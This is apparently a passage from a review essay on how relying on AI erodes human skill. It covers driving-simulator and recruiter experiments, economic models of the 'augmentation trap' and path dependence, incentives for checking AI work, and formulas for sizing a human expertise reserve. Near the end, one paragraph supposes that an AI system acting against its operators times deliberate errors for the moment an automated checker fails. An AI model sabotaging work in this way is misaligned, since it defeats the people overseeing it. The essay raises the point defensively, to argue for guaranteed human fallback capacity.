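The difference is close to zero on bends that learners take well with or without help, and on bends where they fail even with help. It is large where they can succeed with help but not yet alone. The assistant compares several possible paths and picks the one that scores best on learnability and good driving, weighted equally. The general method also reduces the expert's share where there is more to learn, multiplying it by one minus the learnability, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At a learnability of 0.75, the expert's share would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and the learner would do most of the steering.

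Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 60 people in a driving simulator. Thirty drove laps of a race track and 30 practised parallel parking. The researchers divided each group equally among the new method, ordinary shared control and practice without help. Everyone drove unaided before and after.

On the track, the new method improved unaided lap times about five times as much as ordinary shared control did. In parking, its advantage was more than sevenfold when people started from an unfamiliar angle, but much less clear when they started from a familiar one. These ratios don't show how large the improvements were, and seven times a tiny improvement may still be small.

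People who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than people who used the new method, but they had more than twice as many collisions while practising. They also made significantly smaller gains in smoothness and in similarity to an expert's driving. The new method is therefore most attractive where mistakes in training are expensive or dangerous. In a simulator, where crashes do no damage, a company that cares mainly about speed might do better to let people practise alone.

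Each group had only ten people, so a few unusually quick learners could have changed these results considerably. Srivastava and colleagues also don't describe the groups as randomly assigned, which makes this weaker evidence than the other trials. They present the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, but they tested it on people learning a skill, not on experts at risk of losing one.

### Short sessions and early tests

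Most participants in these trials used AI for between ten minutes and an hour and took the test straight afterwards. The Turkish students had four sessions. An engineer may use AI every working day for years, and multiplying the effect of an hour won't give the effect of years. The harm could accumulate, level off as people learn which work they need to do themselves, or disappear when they are given time to study.

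An immediate test may also understate or exaggerate the harm. People who only watched an AI solve a problem may remember enough to pass a test five minutes later but not a month later. People who have just lost their assistant may do worse because they are annoyed or out of rhythm, then recover within the hour. Contractor and Reyes tested people after a week and found that most of the benefit had lasted. A loss can also last for weeks. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot and took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used the chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower.

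Small samples make the size of the effects uncertain. With 26 people in each group, Shen and Tamkin had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was large, about 0.8 standard deviations. Small trials that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant. Researchers need nearly 400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, like the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

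The assistants also differed from those many people now use. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had to type questions into a chat window, which made some of them think about what they were asking. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents that write and test a whole program by themselves, because the person does even less.

Even a long trial with a delayed test would measure only part of what people need to take back control. The quiz on Trio tests whether someone understands the library, but a person who takes over from an AI also has to work out what it did and which parts are wrong. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that no existing study can replace a delayed test of whether people can still check work without AI.

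Researchers could run such a trial by giving some experienced engineers AI for six months, having others work without it, and asking both groups to repair a half-finished program before and after. The difficulty would be keeping the second group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the study lasted only about an hour.

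## Economic models of how productivity-driven allocation erodes skill

No trial has followed people who gave work to AI for ten years and then had to do it themselves, so economists and mathematicians have modelled what might happen over such long periods. The researchers assume how skill grows and fades, then calculate what a person or firm would do. Most of the numbers are illustrative, so a manager can't use them to predict how much skill a team will lose. The models are more useful for working out whether a firm would stop handing work to AI if it knew its staff were losing skill.

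### Output now and skill later

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker and a decision-maker who chooses what share of the work to give to AI. They call this share u, and it lies between 0 and 1. S is the worker's skill, measured by what the worker would produce without AI. Output is then:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first part is the work the person still does, and the second is the gain from using AI. Alpha (α) is the gain that doesn't depend on who uses the AI, and beta (β) measures how much the gain depends on the user's skill. Drafting reports from a template has a high α and a low β, because a senior partner gets little more out of the AI than a new recruit. Gamma (γ) reduces the gain from each further increase in AI use, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

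The second equation describes skill:

change in skill per year = κ × [(1 − u) × full skill − S]

A person's skill moves towards the level that matches the share of the work they still do, so someone who gives half the work to AI ends up with half their full skill. The parameter kappa (κ) sets the speed. If κ is 0.3, half the gap between the person's current skill and that level closes in about 2.3 years, whether they are losing skill or regaining it.

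The decision-maker tries to maximize total future output but gives later output less weight. The discount rate, delta (δ), sets how much less. A rate of 0.1 corresponds roughly to planning ten years ahead.

If α, β, γ and full skill are all 1, κ is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, output simplifies to S + u − u². Handing slightly more work to AI then raises today's output at a rate of 1 − 2u, but it also erodes skill at a rate of 0.3. Each unit of skill is worth 1/(δ + κ) = 2.5 units of output over time, so this erosion lowers future output at a rate of 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. The best share of work to hand to AI is where the gain equals the loss, and solving 1 − 2u = 0.75 gives 12.5%.

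Output rises at once from 1 to about 1.11. Skill then falls towards 0.875, which lowers output. After about seven years output drops below 1, and it eventually settles near 0.98, slightly less than the worker produced before using AI.

### Why a far-sighted manager still adopts

The manager in this example foresaw both the gains and the losses. Discounted at a rate of 0.1, total future output is 10 without AI and 10.156 with it. The gains of the first seven years are worth 0.215, while all the later losses are worth only 0.059 because they are small and come late. Caosun and Aral call the result steady-state loss. Warning managers about deskilling may therefore not change what they do.

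Dropping the AI later would also lower discounted total output. If the manager does so once output has settled at 0.98, output falls to 0.875 and takes seven years to recover. The discounted total is 9.84 if the manager keeps using the AI and 9.69 if the manager stops.

A better AI changes the long-run result. The table keeps the other numbers fixed and varies α.

| α | Share of work given to AI | Output at first | Output in the long run | Long-run output if the AI is then withdrawn |
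|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 37.5% | 1.42 | 1.05 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 1.86 | 1.23 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The manager adopts AI only if α is above 0.75. Adoption lowers long-run output when α is between 0.75 and 1.25, and raises output when α is above 1.25. When α is 2.75 or higher, the AI gets all the work.

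Firms lose long-run output only when the AI is moderately useful, but their ability to take back control (last column) keeps falling as the AI improves. A firm with no long-run loss may therefore be much less able to manage without its AI than a firm that has one.

### Short horizons and the augmentation trap

So far, the manager has looked as far ahead as the worker. Now suppose the manager expects to leave the job in three years, which Caosun and Aral represent with a discount rate of 0.33. This manager gets much of the early gain and leaves before most of the loss. The next table returns to an α of 1, and its last column shows the worker's total output, discounted at the worker's own rate of 0.1.

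| Manager's planning horizon | Share of work given to AI | Output at first | Output in the long run | Skill in the long run | Total value to the worker (10 without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 10.16 |
| Three years | 26% | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 9.97 |
| One year | 38% | 1.24 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 9.48 |
| Today only | 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 8.75 |

Caosun and Aral call it the augmentation trap when the total falls below what it would have been without AI. In this example, a manager causes this trap by planning less than about three years and four months ahead. The manager in the bottom row follows the productivity rule, handing work to AI as long as this adds to today's output. Output first rises by a quarter but eventually falls to a quarter below where it started.

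The three-year manager's choice costs the worker only 0.3% of the total. The calculation also treats the worker's output as their income, but an employee on a fixed salary may lose nothing until they look for another job.

But workers may value skill for reasons besides output, such as being able to change employers. If these reasons make each unit of skill worth about a sixth more to a worker than it adds to output, even the ten-year manager puts that worker in the trap. An organisation that might lose its AI has a similar problem, because its managers' output figures leave out the value of unaided skill during an outage.

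When β is below 1, AI helps beginners more than experts, so beginners hand over more work to it and get less practice. Caosun and Aral show that this can permanently split a team. In their example, where full skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 lose all their skill, while those who start above it become experts. The threshold is calculated for a manager who puts no weight on future skill, so fewer beginners would presumably lose their skill under a far-sighted manager.

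### Two possible outcomes

A similar split can appear among people who don't plan at all. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who delegates more when the AI's results have been better than their own, and less when they have been worse. The learner's skill improves with independent work and fades with delegation.

If the share of work delegated to AI is fixed, a learner's skill settles at the same level wherever it started. If the share responds to results, there are two stable outcomes, and where the learner starts determines which one they reach (path dependence). They either become fully skilled and stop delegating, or delegate everything and lose all skill. Someone who falls below the AI's level delegates more, practises less and falls further behind.

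Huang and Vishnoi measure skill on a scale from 0 to 1. In their standard example, the AI's level is 0.5, and a learner with the same skill becomes an expert if they delegate slightly less than a third of their work, but fully dependent if they delegate slightly more. If the AI's level is 0.8, the same learner's tipping point is 11% or lower, according to the equations. Better AI therefore makes dependence more likely. People also take longer to notice a loss of skill, because the results look good for longer.

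The tipping point is lower for people with less skill, so a limit on AI use that would have protected someone's skill in their first year may be too loose by their third. An employer can break the cycle of skill loss by fixing how much of the work each person does alone, because the cycle depends on people adjusting that share themselves.

### How a temporary advantage becomes permanent

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies when a whole population would go back to working without AI. In the model, an expert's unaided work is worth 1, and the value of AI-assisted work can change, for example when prices do. People tend to copy colleagues who are doing better.

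If skills didn't fade, people would adopt AI when its value rose above 1 and drop it when its value fell below 1. When skills do fade, experts still adopt AI only above 1, but its value has to fall to 0.32 before a population of users goes back to working without it. The first people to return have almost no skill left, so nobody wants to copy them, and many give up before they have relearned enough. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 0.49. Faster skill loss doesn't change the threshold, but it makes it easier for a population to become dependent.

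Lambiotte also simulated a period of low prices, in a version of the model where people occasionally choose at random. The value of AI-assisted work temporarily rose from 0.6 to 1.2. Every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI when the increase lasted 15 units of time, but none did when it lasted 17. After the longer period, most people kept using AI at a value of 0.6, although they could have been producing 1 as experts.

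If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units are about four months. That figure also assumes that skills adapt over about five weeks, so it isn't a forecast. Caosun and Aral assume that skills have a half-life of 2.3 years. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that imply half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills. If skills fade more slowly, the low prices would have to last longer to have the same effect.

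Frigerio and colleagues find the same two stable outcomes in a closely related model. Their result adds little independent support, because all these models assume that skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. None of them shows that a real workforce has been locked in.

Lambiotte's most practical result is that the outcome depends on who holds the skill, as well as on the average level. Populations in which 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6 could end up either fully dependent on AI or fully independent of it. In this example, a unit of skill held by someone still working without AI influenced the outcome about three times as much as a unit held by an AI user. An employer who tracks only average skill could therefore miss the loss of the few people who make a return to working without AI possible.

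These results apply to people who are free to keep using AI. If an outage or a regulator takes it away, everyone has to work without it at once, and the outcome depends on how much skill they have left and how fast they relearn. At Caosun and Aral's relearning rate, someone who has lost all their skill needs 2.3 years to regain half of it and 7.7 years to regain 90%.

### Paying people to check a machine that is usually right

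A firm might hope to preserve skill by having people check the AI's work, but this can succeed only if they actually check it. Wharton professors Bastani and Cachon showed that motivating people to check gets more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose that checking an item properly takes effort that a reviewer values at $10. The firm can't see whether the reviewer made that effort, so it can only pay a bonus when the final result is correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $100. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $1,000. Suppose also that an uncaught error costs the firm $5,000.

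| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per item | Expected loss per item if nobody checks | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $500 | Pay for checking |
| 5% | $200 | $250 | Pay for checking |
| 2% | $500 | $100 | Don't check |
| 1% | $1,000 | $50 | Don't check |

If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, $10 of effort spent checking would prevent an average loss of $50, but the firm would have to pay at least $1,000 to get that effort. Accepting the errors is cheaper, but then nobody practises finding them. The firm is also better off with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time than with one that is wrong 5% of the time, because checking the more accurate one costs twice as much. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". According to Wharton's summary of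 the research, firms may respond to this paradox by delaying advanced AI, relying on it entirely or preferring a less reliable system.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Simple bonuses like those above have to grow in proportion to one divided by the error rate. More complicated schemes also have to pay more as errors become rarer, as long as pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, but the proven minimum for these schemes grows much more slowly. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the simple bonus grows a hundredfold, while the proven minimum for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk triples.

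The condition on pay also leaves the firm a possible solution, which is to compare the AI's draft with the reviewer's version and pay only for real errors that the reviewer corrects. At $1,000 per correction and an error rate of 1%, a reviewer would be paid about once in every hundred items, or $10 per item on average. Many people would demand higher average pay to accept such an irregular income, especially if errors became even rarer.

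Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If the firm puts a known error into 5% of the items and pays $200 for each one caught, checking is worth the effort no matter how rare real errors are. Reviewers also get regular practice, and the firm learns how many errors they miss. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the planted kind.

It would also help if the AI failed in predictable places. Suppose it errs on 1% of items, all within a recognisable tenth of them. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a bonus of $100 is enough, and the cost averages only $10 across all items. Checking would be worthwhile again, though reviewers would get no practice on the other nine-tenths.

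Few employees are paid like this, and many take care because they are conscientious or afraid of losing their jobs. The threat of dismissal also deters carelessness less when errors are rare. Conscientious employees might stay careful even then, so the paradox is better evidence about the direction of the problem than about its cost.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* directly tested whether better AI makes people less careful. The experiment used 181 professional recruiters, who were hired to pick job candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications described real people whose mathematics scores were known from an international survey. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications and received feedback on the first 12 to help them learn the task.

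Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main analysis excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI and followed its advice less often. They also did slightly better, though the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on the decisions alone. Dell'Acqua concluded that firms may sometimes get better results from a worse AI.

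Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, disputes this. Collins calculates that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The firm would have got the most accurate decisions, 85% of them right, by using the better AI alone. For accuracy to fall from 85% to 74.4%, recruiters must have overruled the better AI on more than a tenth of the applications, so they were not simply accepting its recommendations.

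Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some". The wording may have affected recruiters more than the numbers did. Collins doubts that another experiment would find the same difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

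This criticism is convincing about accuracy. The experiment doesn't give firms a good reason to buy a worse AI. The result on effort fits Bastani and Cachon's theory and matters more for taking back control, since people who spend less time judging applications get less practice. But Dell'Acqua didn't test the recruiters without AI afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that any of them lost skill.

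### What happens when the assumptions change

Caosun and Aral's long-run loss depends, among other assumptions, on the AI never improving. In the example above, if α rises from 1 to 1.5 while the worker's skill is fading, the firm ends up with a long-run gain instead of a loss. A manager who expects this has even less reason to preserve the worker's skill. Assuming that the AI never improves therefore probably overstates the danger to output and understates the danger to people's ability to take over.

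The model also assumes that skill fades as fast as people learn it. If it fades only a third as fast, the best policy gives the AI about 31% of the work instead of 12.5%. Skill still ends up at about 0.87, but output settles at about 1.08, above the original level. Slower fading removes the loss of output but hardly protects skill, because the manager responds by using more AI.

Evidence on the true rates is poor. The three radiologists who stopped using AI appeared to recover within three months, while airline pilots keep much of their manual control for years, so a single rate can't describe both. Caosun and Aral's general argument still holds if the rates are unequal, but nobody can yet say for most jobs whether long-run output would rise or fall.

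The model also leaves out any skills that people gain by using AI. A programmer who delegates routine code may get better at designing systems, and some of the trials found that AI helped people learn. In the worked example, new skills worth 1.6% of the original output would cancel the long-run loss. But some of these skills, such as writing good instructions for an AI, are useless when the AI is unavailable, so they could make a worker more productive on ordinary days without improving the fallback.

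Caosun and Aral compared one part of the model with existing experiments. They estimated β from how much judgement each occupation requires, and these estimates correctly separated jobs in which AI mainly helped weaker workers from jobs in which it mainly helped stronger ones. This supports how they describe AI's benefits, but it doesn't test their prediction that skill erodes over years.

### When the models favour full automation

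If only output counts, handing all the work to AI is often optimal in these models. In Caosun and Aral's model, full automation raises long-run output when the AI alone produces more than a fully skilled person and the gain outweighs the future value of skill. They give data entry and standard letters as examples. In Lambiotte's model, a population of experts is right to adopt an AI that stays worth more than 1. Huang and Vishnoi never reach this conclusion, but only because they assume that a fully skilled person is at least as good as any AI, which is already false for some tasks.

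There is also a case for automating part of the work completely, as the radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues suggested. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. People made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, and when they were left with only the uncertain cases, seeing the AI's predictions added almost nothing. Dividing the cases this way also avoids paying people to check answers that are nearly always right.

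Outages alone may not change the answer. When α is 3, the worker eventually produces 2 with the AI and nothing without it. Even if the AI were unavailable a third of the time, average output would be about 1.33, still better than 1. A firm that can make up lost work later might reasonably let its people's skill disappear, but a hospital or an air traffic control centre can't make up for a day without service by working faster the next day. So the case for keeping people in practice depends on how much harm an interruption does, which none of these models includes.

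## Calculating how much human ability to keep in reserve

A hospital may know that an interruption would do serious harm without knowing how much skill its staff need to get through one. Gan and Gan propose a way to calculate this. An organisation picks a type of error, such as a security hole in a software change, and decides what share of these errors its staff must be able to catch while the automated checker is unavailable. It then works out how much expertise this takes and tests whether the staff have it.

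The requirement has to name a specific task, because a larger headcount doesn't guarantee enough people for each task. At ICLR, a large AI conference, submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025, and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%, so each had about a fifth more papers to handle. A count of reviewers alone would have suggested that the conference had capacity to spare.

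### Measuring how well people find errors

A reviewer who rejects every change catches every error, so a test also has to count false alarms, which here are sound changes that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Psychologists combine the two rates in the sensitivity index, d' (pronounced "d prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.645. Someone who catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes has a d' of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Someone who only guesses rejects sound changes at the same rate as errors, so their d' is 0.

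The squared d' values of independent sources of evidence add up. In Gan and Gan's illustration, people without special training have a squared d' of 0.25. The reviewers above have a squared d' of 1.645² = 2.71, so their expertise contributes 2.71 − 0.25 = 2.46. With the automated checker, they catch 91.1% of errors at the same false-alarm rate, which gives a squared d' of 8.96, so the checker contributes 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25.

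To catch 90% of errors without the checker, the reviewers would need a d' of 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93, or 8.56 when squared. Subtracting the 0.25 that anyone could contribute leaves 8.31, about 3.4 times the reviewers' current expertise. The same calculation works for other targets.

| Share of errors to catch without the checker | Expertise needed with 5% false alarms | Expertise needed with 20% false alarms |
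|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| 75% | 5.13 | 2.05 |
| 90% | 8.31 | 4.26 |
| 99% | 15.5 | 9.8 |

People can therefore partly make up for missing expertise by accepting more false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 400 changes contain an error. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% means wrongly holding back 76 of the 380 sound changes instead of 19. That may be reasonable during a short emergency, though someone has to deal with the changes held back.

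Real errors may be too rare for a test, but an organisation can plant known ones, as in the payment scheme that Yin and colleagues proposed. With 100 faulty and 100 sound changes, the estimate of d' has a standard error of about 0.25. This is accurate enough to distinguish reviewers who catch half the errors from those who catch 90%, but too rough to detect a 15% loss of expertise. To measure such a loss, the organisation has to use more cases, wait longer between tests or pool the results of many people.

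The test cases also have to resemble what people would face in a real interruption. If the checker fails because the software has changed, reviewers will have to work through unfamiliar code without it.

The organisation can also score the checker alone on the same cases. If people make full use of the checker's output, their squared d' when working with it should equal their squared d' alone plus the checker's squared d'. A lower figure means that people and the checker rely on overlapping information or that people accept its answers without thinking. If the checker's score falls on new cases, it may have stopped covering part of the work without anyone noticing.

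### How a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including all the harm from missed errors. Expertise shrinks by 15% per period unless the organisation replaces it. The checker is down a fifth of the time, and each outage lasts about eight periods on average. The results below come from this model, with parameters chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

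| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Expertise | Errors caught while the checker works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The best checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works, and lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% when it first fails after working well for a long time. People with no special training would catch 12.6%.

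Expertise adds little to a very good checker. With the weakest checker, the first unit of expertise raises the share of errors caught from 47% to 59%. With the best one, it adds only about 0.2 percentage points, because the checker already catches 99% of errors with almost no help. The same unit would add 17 points during an interruption, but the checker works four-fifths of the time, so an organisation that has the best one gains much less from training its staff.

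This organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, like the far-sighted manager in Caosun and Aral's model of the augmentation trap. Over a long simulation it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker, but it misses far more during interruptions (41.3% compared with 23.0%). The better checker is the right choice if only the total number of missed errors matters.

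The gap also narrows to about 6 points within ten periods, because the organisation starts retraining at once and the training takes effect in the next period. The model does not specify how long a period is, which matters because poor checking may be tolerable for ten weeks but would not be for ten years.

The result holds only if expertise and the checker are substitutes. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by raising warnings that only a specialist can interpret. Improving such a tool could give an organisation more reason to train people. The model also leaves out automation bias. Staff who defer to the checker would catch fewer errors while it is working than the table suggests.

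The pattern of interruptions matters as well as their total length. Two checkers may both be down 20% of the time, one for many short spells and the other for a few long ones. With the middle checker, the first unit of expertise is always worth 2.46 (in the model's units of cost) if interruptions come and go at random. If they tend to last, it is worth only 1.98 while the checker works, but 4.38 once an interruption has begun. An organisation that faces long interruptions therefore has the strongest incentive to train people after an interruption has begun, which is too late to protect the first decisions.

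### Covering the delay before training helps

Gan and Gan calculate how large a reserve must be to last until new training takes effect. Suppose that staff need expertise of 1, in whatever units the organisation uses, and lose 10% of their remaining expertise each period. If training starts when the checker fails and begins to help four periods later, the existing staff have to cover the current period and the next three.

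If they start with exactly 1, they have 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To have 1 left in the last of the four periods, they must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372, which then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and 1. The general formula is:

starting expertise = required expertise / (share that survives each period)^(delay − 1)

These starting amounts, for a requirement of 1, show how strongly the answer depends on how fast skill fades and how long training takes.

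| Expertise lost per period | Training helps after 2 periods | After 4 periods | After 8 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 4.77 |

If the reviewers in the earlier illustration lose 10% of their expertise each period, they would need to start with 8.31 × 1.372 = 11.4 to keep catching 90% of errors for all four periods. If they started with only 8.31, their expertise would be 27% too low in the fourth period, and they would catch about 81% of errors. Some organisations could accept that drop of 9 percentage points.

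Several things reduce the required reserve. If people already in training add 0.1 each period, a starting stock of 1 is enough. Reviewers may also keep their skill by checking work by hand during the interruption. If the interruption lasts only two periods, the reserve has to cover only those two.

Staff turnover increases the starting amount needed. If a tenth of the experts also leave each period and their replacements have none of the skill, only 81% of the skill (0.9 × 0.9) remains after each period, and the starting amount rises from 1.37 to 1.88. An organisation can estimate the loss rate from repeated tests and the delay from how long past trainees took to become competent. The 10% and the four periods are hypothetical.

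### Lowest expected cost or a guaranteed minimum

The calculation for the five engineers who hand their code changes to AI minimised expected cost, so a rare failure had little effect on the result. A regulator or a cautious board may instead require staff to catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails, however rarely that happens.

Gan and Gan estimate what this guarantee would cost in their simulation if all three organisations started with expertise of 2.5.

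| Checker | Lowest expected cost per period | Extra cost of the guarantee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.835 | 0 | 1.835 |
| Middle | 1.203 | 0 | 1.203 |
| Best | 0.701 | 0.106 | 0.807 |

The guarantee adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them would keep enough expertise anyway. With the best checker, it raises the total cost by about 15%, but that total is still a third lower than with the middle checker. So, in this illustration at least, an organisation that wants a safe fallback should buy the best checker and spend part of the savings on people.

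Another advantage of the guarantee is that nobody has to estimate how often interruptions will happen. An organisation's own records may contain one long outage or none, far too few for a reliable estimate. The guarantee also still provides protection if errors become more frequent during interruptions, for instance because one software update both disables the checker and introduces faults.

An attacker, or an AI system acting against its operators, may cause errors on purpose. The best time to do so would be when the checker fails after a long period without trouble, because the organisation with the best checker then misses 78.5% of errors. With the guarantee, it would miss at most half. But the guarantee covers only the types of error listed in it, and an attacker could invent another type or submit more changes than people have time to inspect.

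A minimum can also waste money where interruptions are rare and missed errors do little harm. A very strict minimum, such as catching 99% of errors with 5% false alarms, requires 6.3 times as much expertise as the organisation with the middle checker has.

An organisation that doesn't bear the full harm from its errors will keep too small a reserve, even by the standard of expected cost. In the simulation, an organisation with the middle checker that bears only 30% of the harm keeps expertise of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors when the checker fails. Meeting the minimum would also cost it more than an organisation that bears all the harm, so the organisations least likely to meet the minimum voluntarily have the most reason to oppose it. Liability for damage would improve their incentives, but even an organisation that pays for all the harm it does may choose a weak fallback,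 as the one with the best checker does.

### Which workers to keep in practice

Gan and Gan treat expertise as a single total, so their calculation doesn't show which employees should have it. Singh and colleagues study this choice for workers who are less productive than the AI. In their two-period model, a firm chooses each worker's "engagement", meaning how much of the work is routed through that worker. Engagement lowers output towards the worker's own level while the AI is working, but when the AI fails, output depends entirely on the worker.

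Suppose that the AI completes 80% of a standard workload correctly and a worker alone completes 50%. If fully engaging the worker lowers output halfway to the worker's level, the firm gets 65% of the workload done correctly while the AI works. It gives up 15 percentage points now in return for a more skilled worker later.

If workers can't leave, the firm does best to set a target level of skill and engage each worker just enough to reach it. The least skilled workers get the most engagement, and those who would stay above the target without it get none. When a worker is far less skilled than the AI, engagement builds more skill but also sacrifices more output, and in the model these two effects cancel. Wages limit the target because each further unit of skill raises the worker's wage by more than the last.

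This advice is questionable when people need to be able to take back control. The model adds up what each worker produces alone, so several mediocre workers can replace one expert. In a real failure, those workers may all be stuck until someone diagnoses the fault. The model also assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, which excludes the case Bainbridge described, where an expert becomes a novice by watching a machine. A firm that followed the advice literally might neglect the experts it would need most in a failure.

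Singh and colleagues also separate two kinds of progress in AI. Capability is how much the AI produces when it works, and reliability is how often it works. If workers can't leave, a firm that expects a more reliable AI engages them less, because it will need them less often. Expecting a more capable AI doesn't change how much the firm engages them, because their skill matters only when the AI is off and its capability is irrelevant. A company whose AI gets much better at writing code but fails as often as before has just as much reason to keep its engineers in practice.

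As Bainbridge argued, reliability also makes skill harder to preserve. With the illustrative learning and forgetting rates in one of the paper's examples, when the AI fails 20% of the time, a worker keeps their skill if 75% of the work goes through them. When the AI fails 1% of the time, the figure rises to 98%.

The answer changes when workers can move to another employer. In the model, market wages are the same everywhere, so firms compete for workers by offering jobs that build skill. This gives firms a reason to engage workers who are already close to the AI's level, because doing so reduces output only slightly and these workers gain the most in the labour market from extra skill. Firms can then shift from engaging the least skilled workers to engaging the most skilled ones below the AI's level. This may be better for taking back control, provided those workers stay.

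A more capable AI now leads to more engagement, because the model assumes that people learn more from an AI that is much better than they are. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement. In one example, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time, and making the AI more reliable than that reduces engagement. Firms rarely deploy an AI that fails so often, so for most real systems the model suggests that better reliability would weaken the incentive to keep people in practice, whether or not those people can leave.

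Mobility can also discourage a firm from building a reserve of skill, even when it has good reasons to, because rivals may hire the people it trains. If workers care little about how much skill a job builds, firms engage them no more than they would if workers couldn't leave, and often less. In another example, one of two identical firms fully engages its workers and the other doesn't engage them at all. The firm that doesn't engage its workers earns 7.732 per worker and the other earns 7.465, because workers move between the firms and take their skill with them. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so the example shows only that free-riding is possible.

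### When people make a better AI worse

People can also reduce the quality of an AI's work, which is a serious argument against keeping them involved. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI, and the two together did the same task. On average, the two together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

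When people were better than the AI, combining the two improved results by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people made results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. Two tasks from one study in the meta-analysis show both patterns.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising types of bird | 81% | 73% | 90% |
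| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

Newer evidence supports this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. This shortfall was smaller when people and AI did separate parts of the work, though the comparison was exploratory and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the difference.

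In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to use people only where they could help. They compared people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions about general knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects. The AI answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the people's majority vote was correct on 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence raised the score to only 69.3%.

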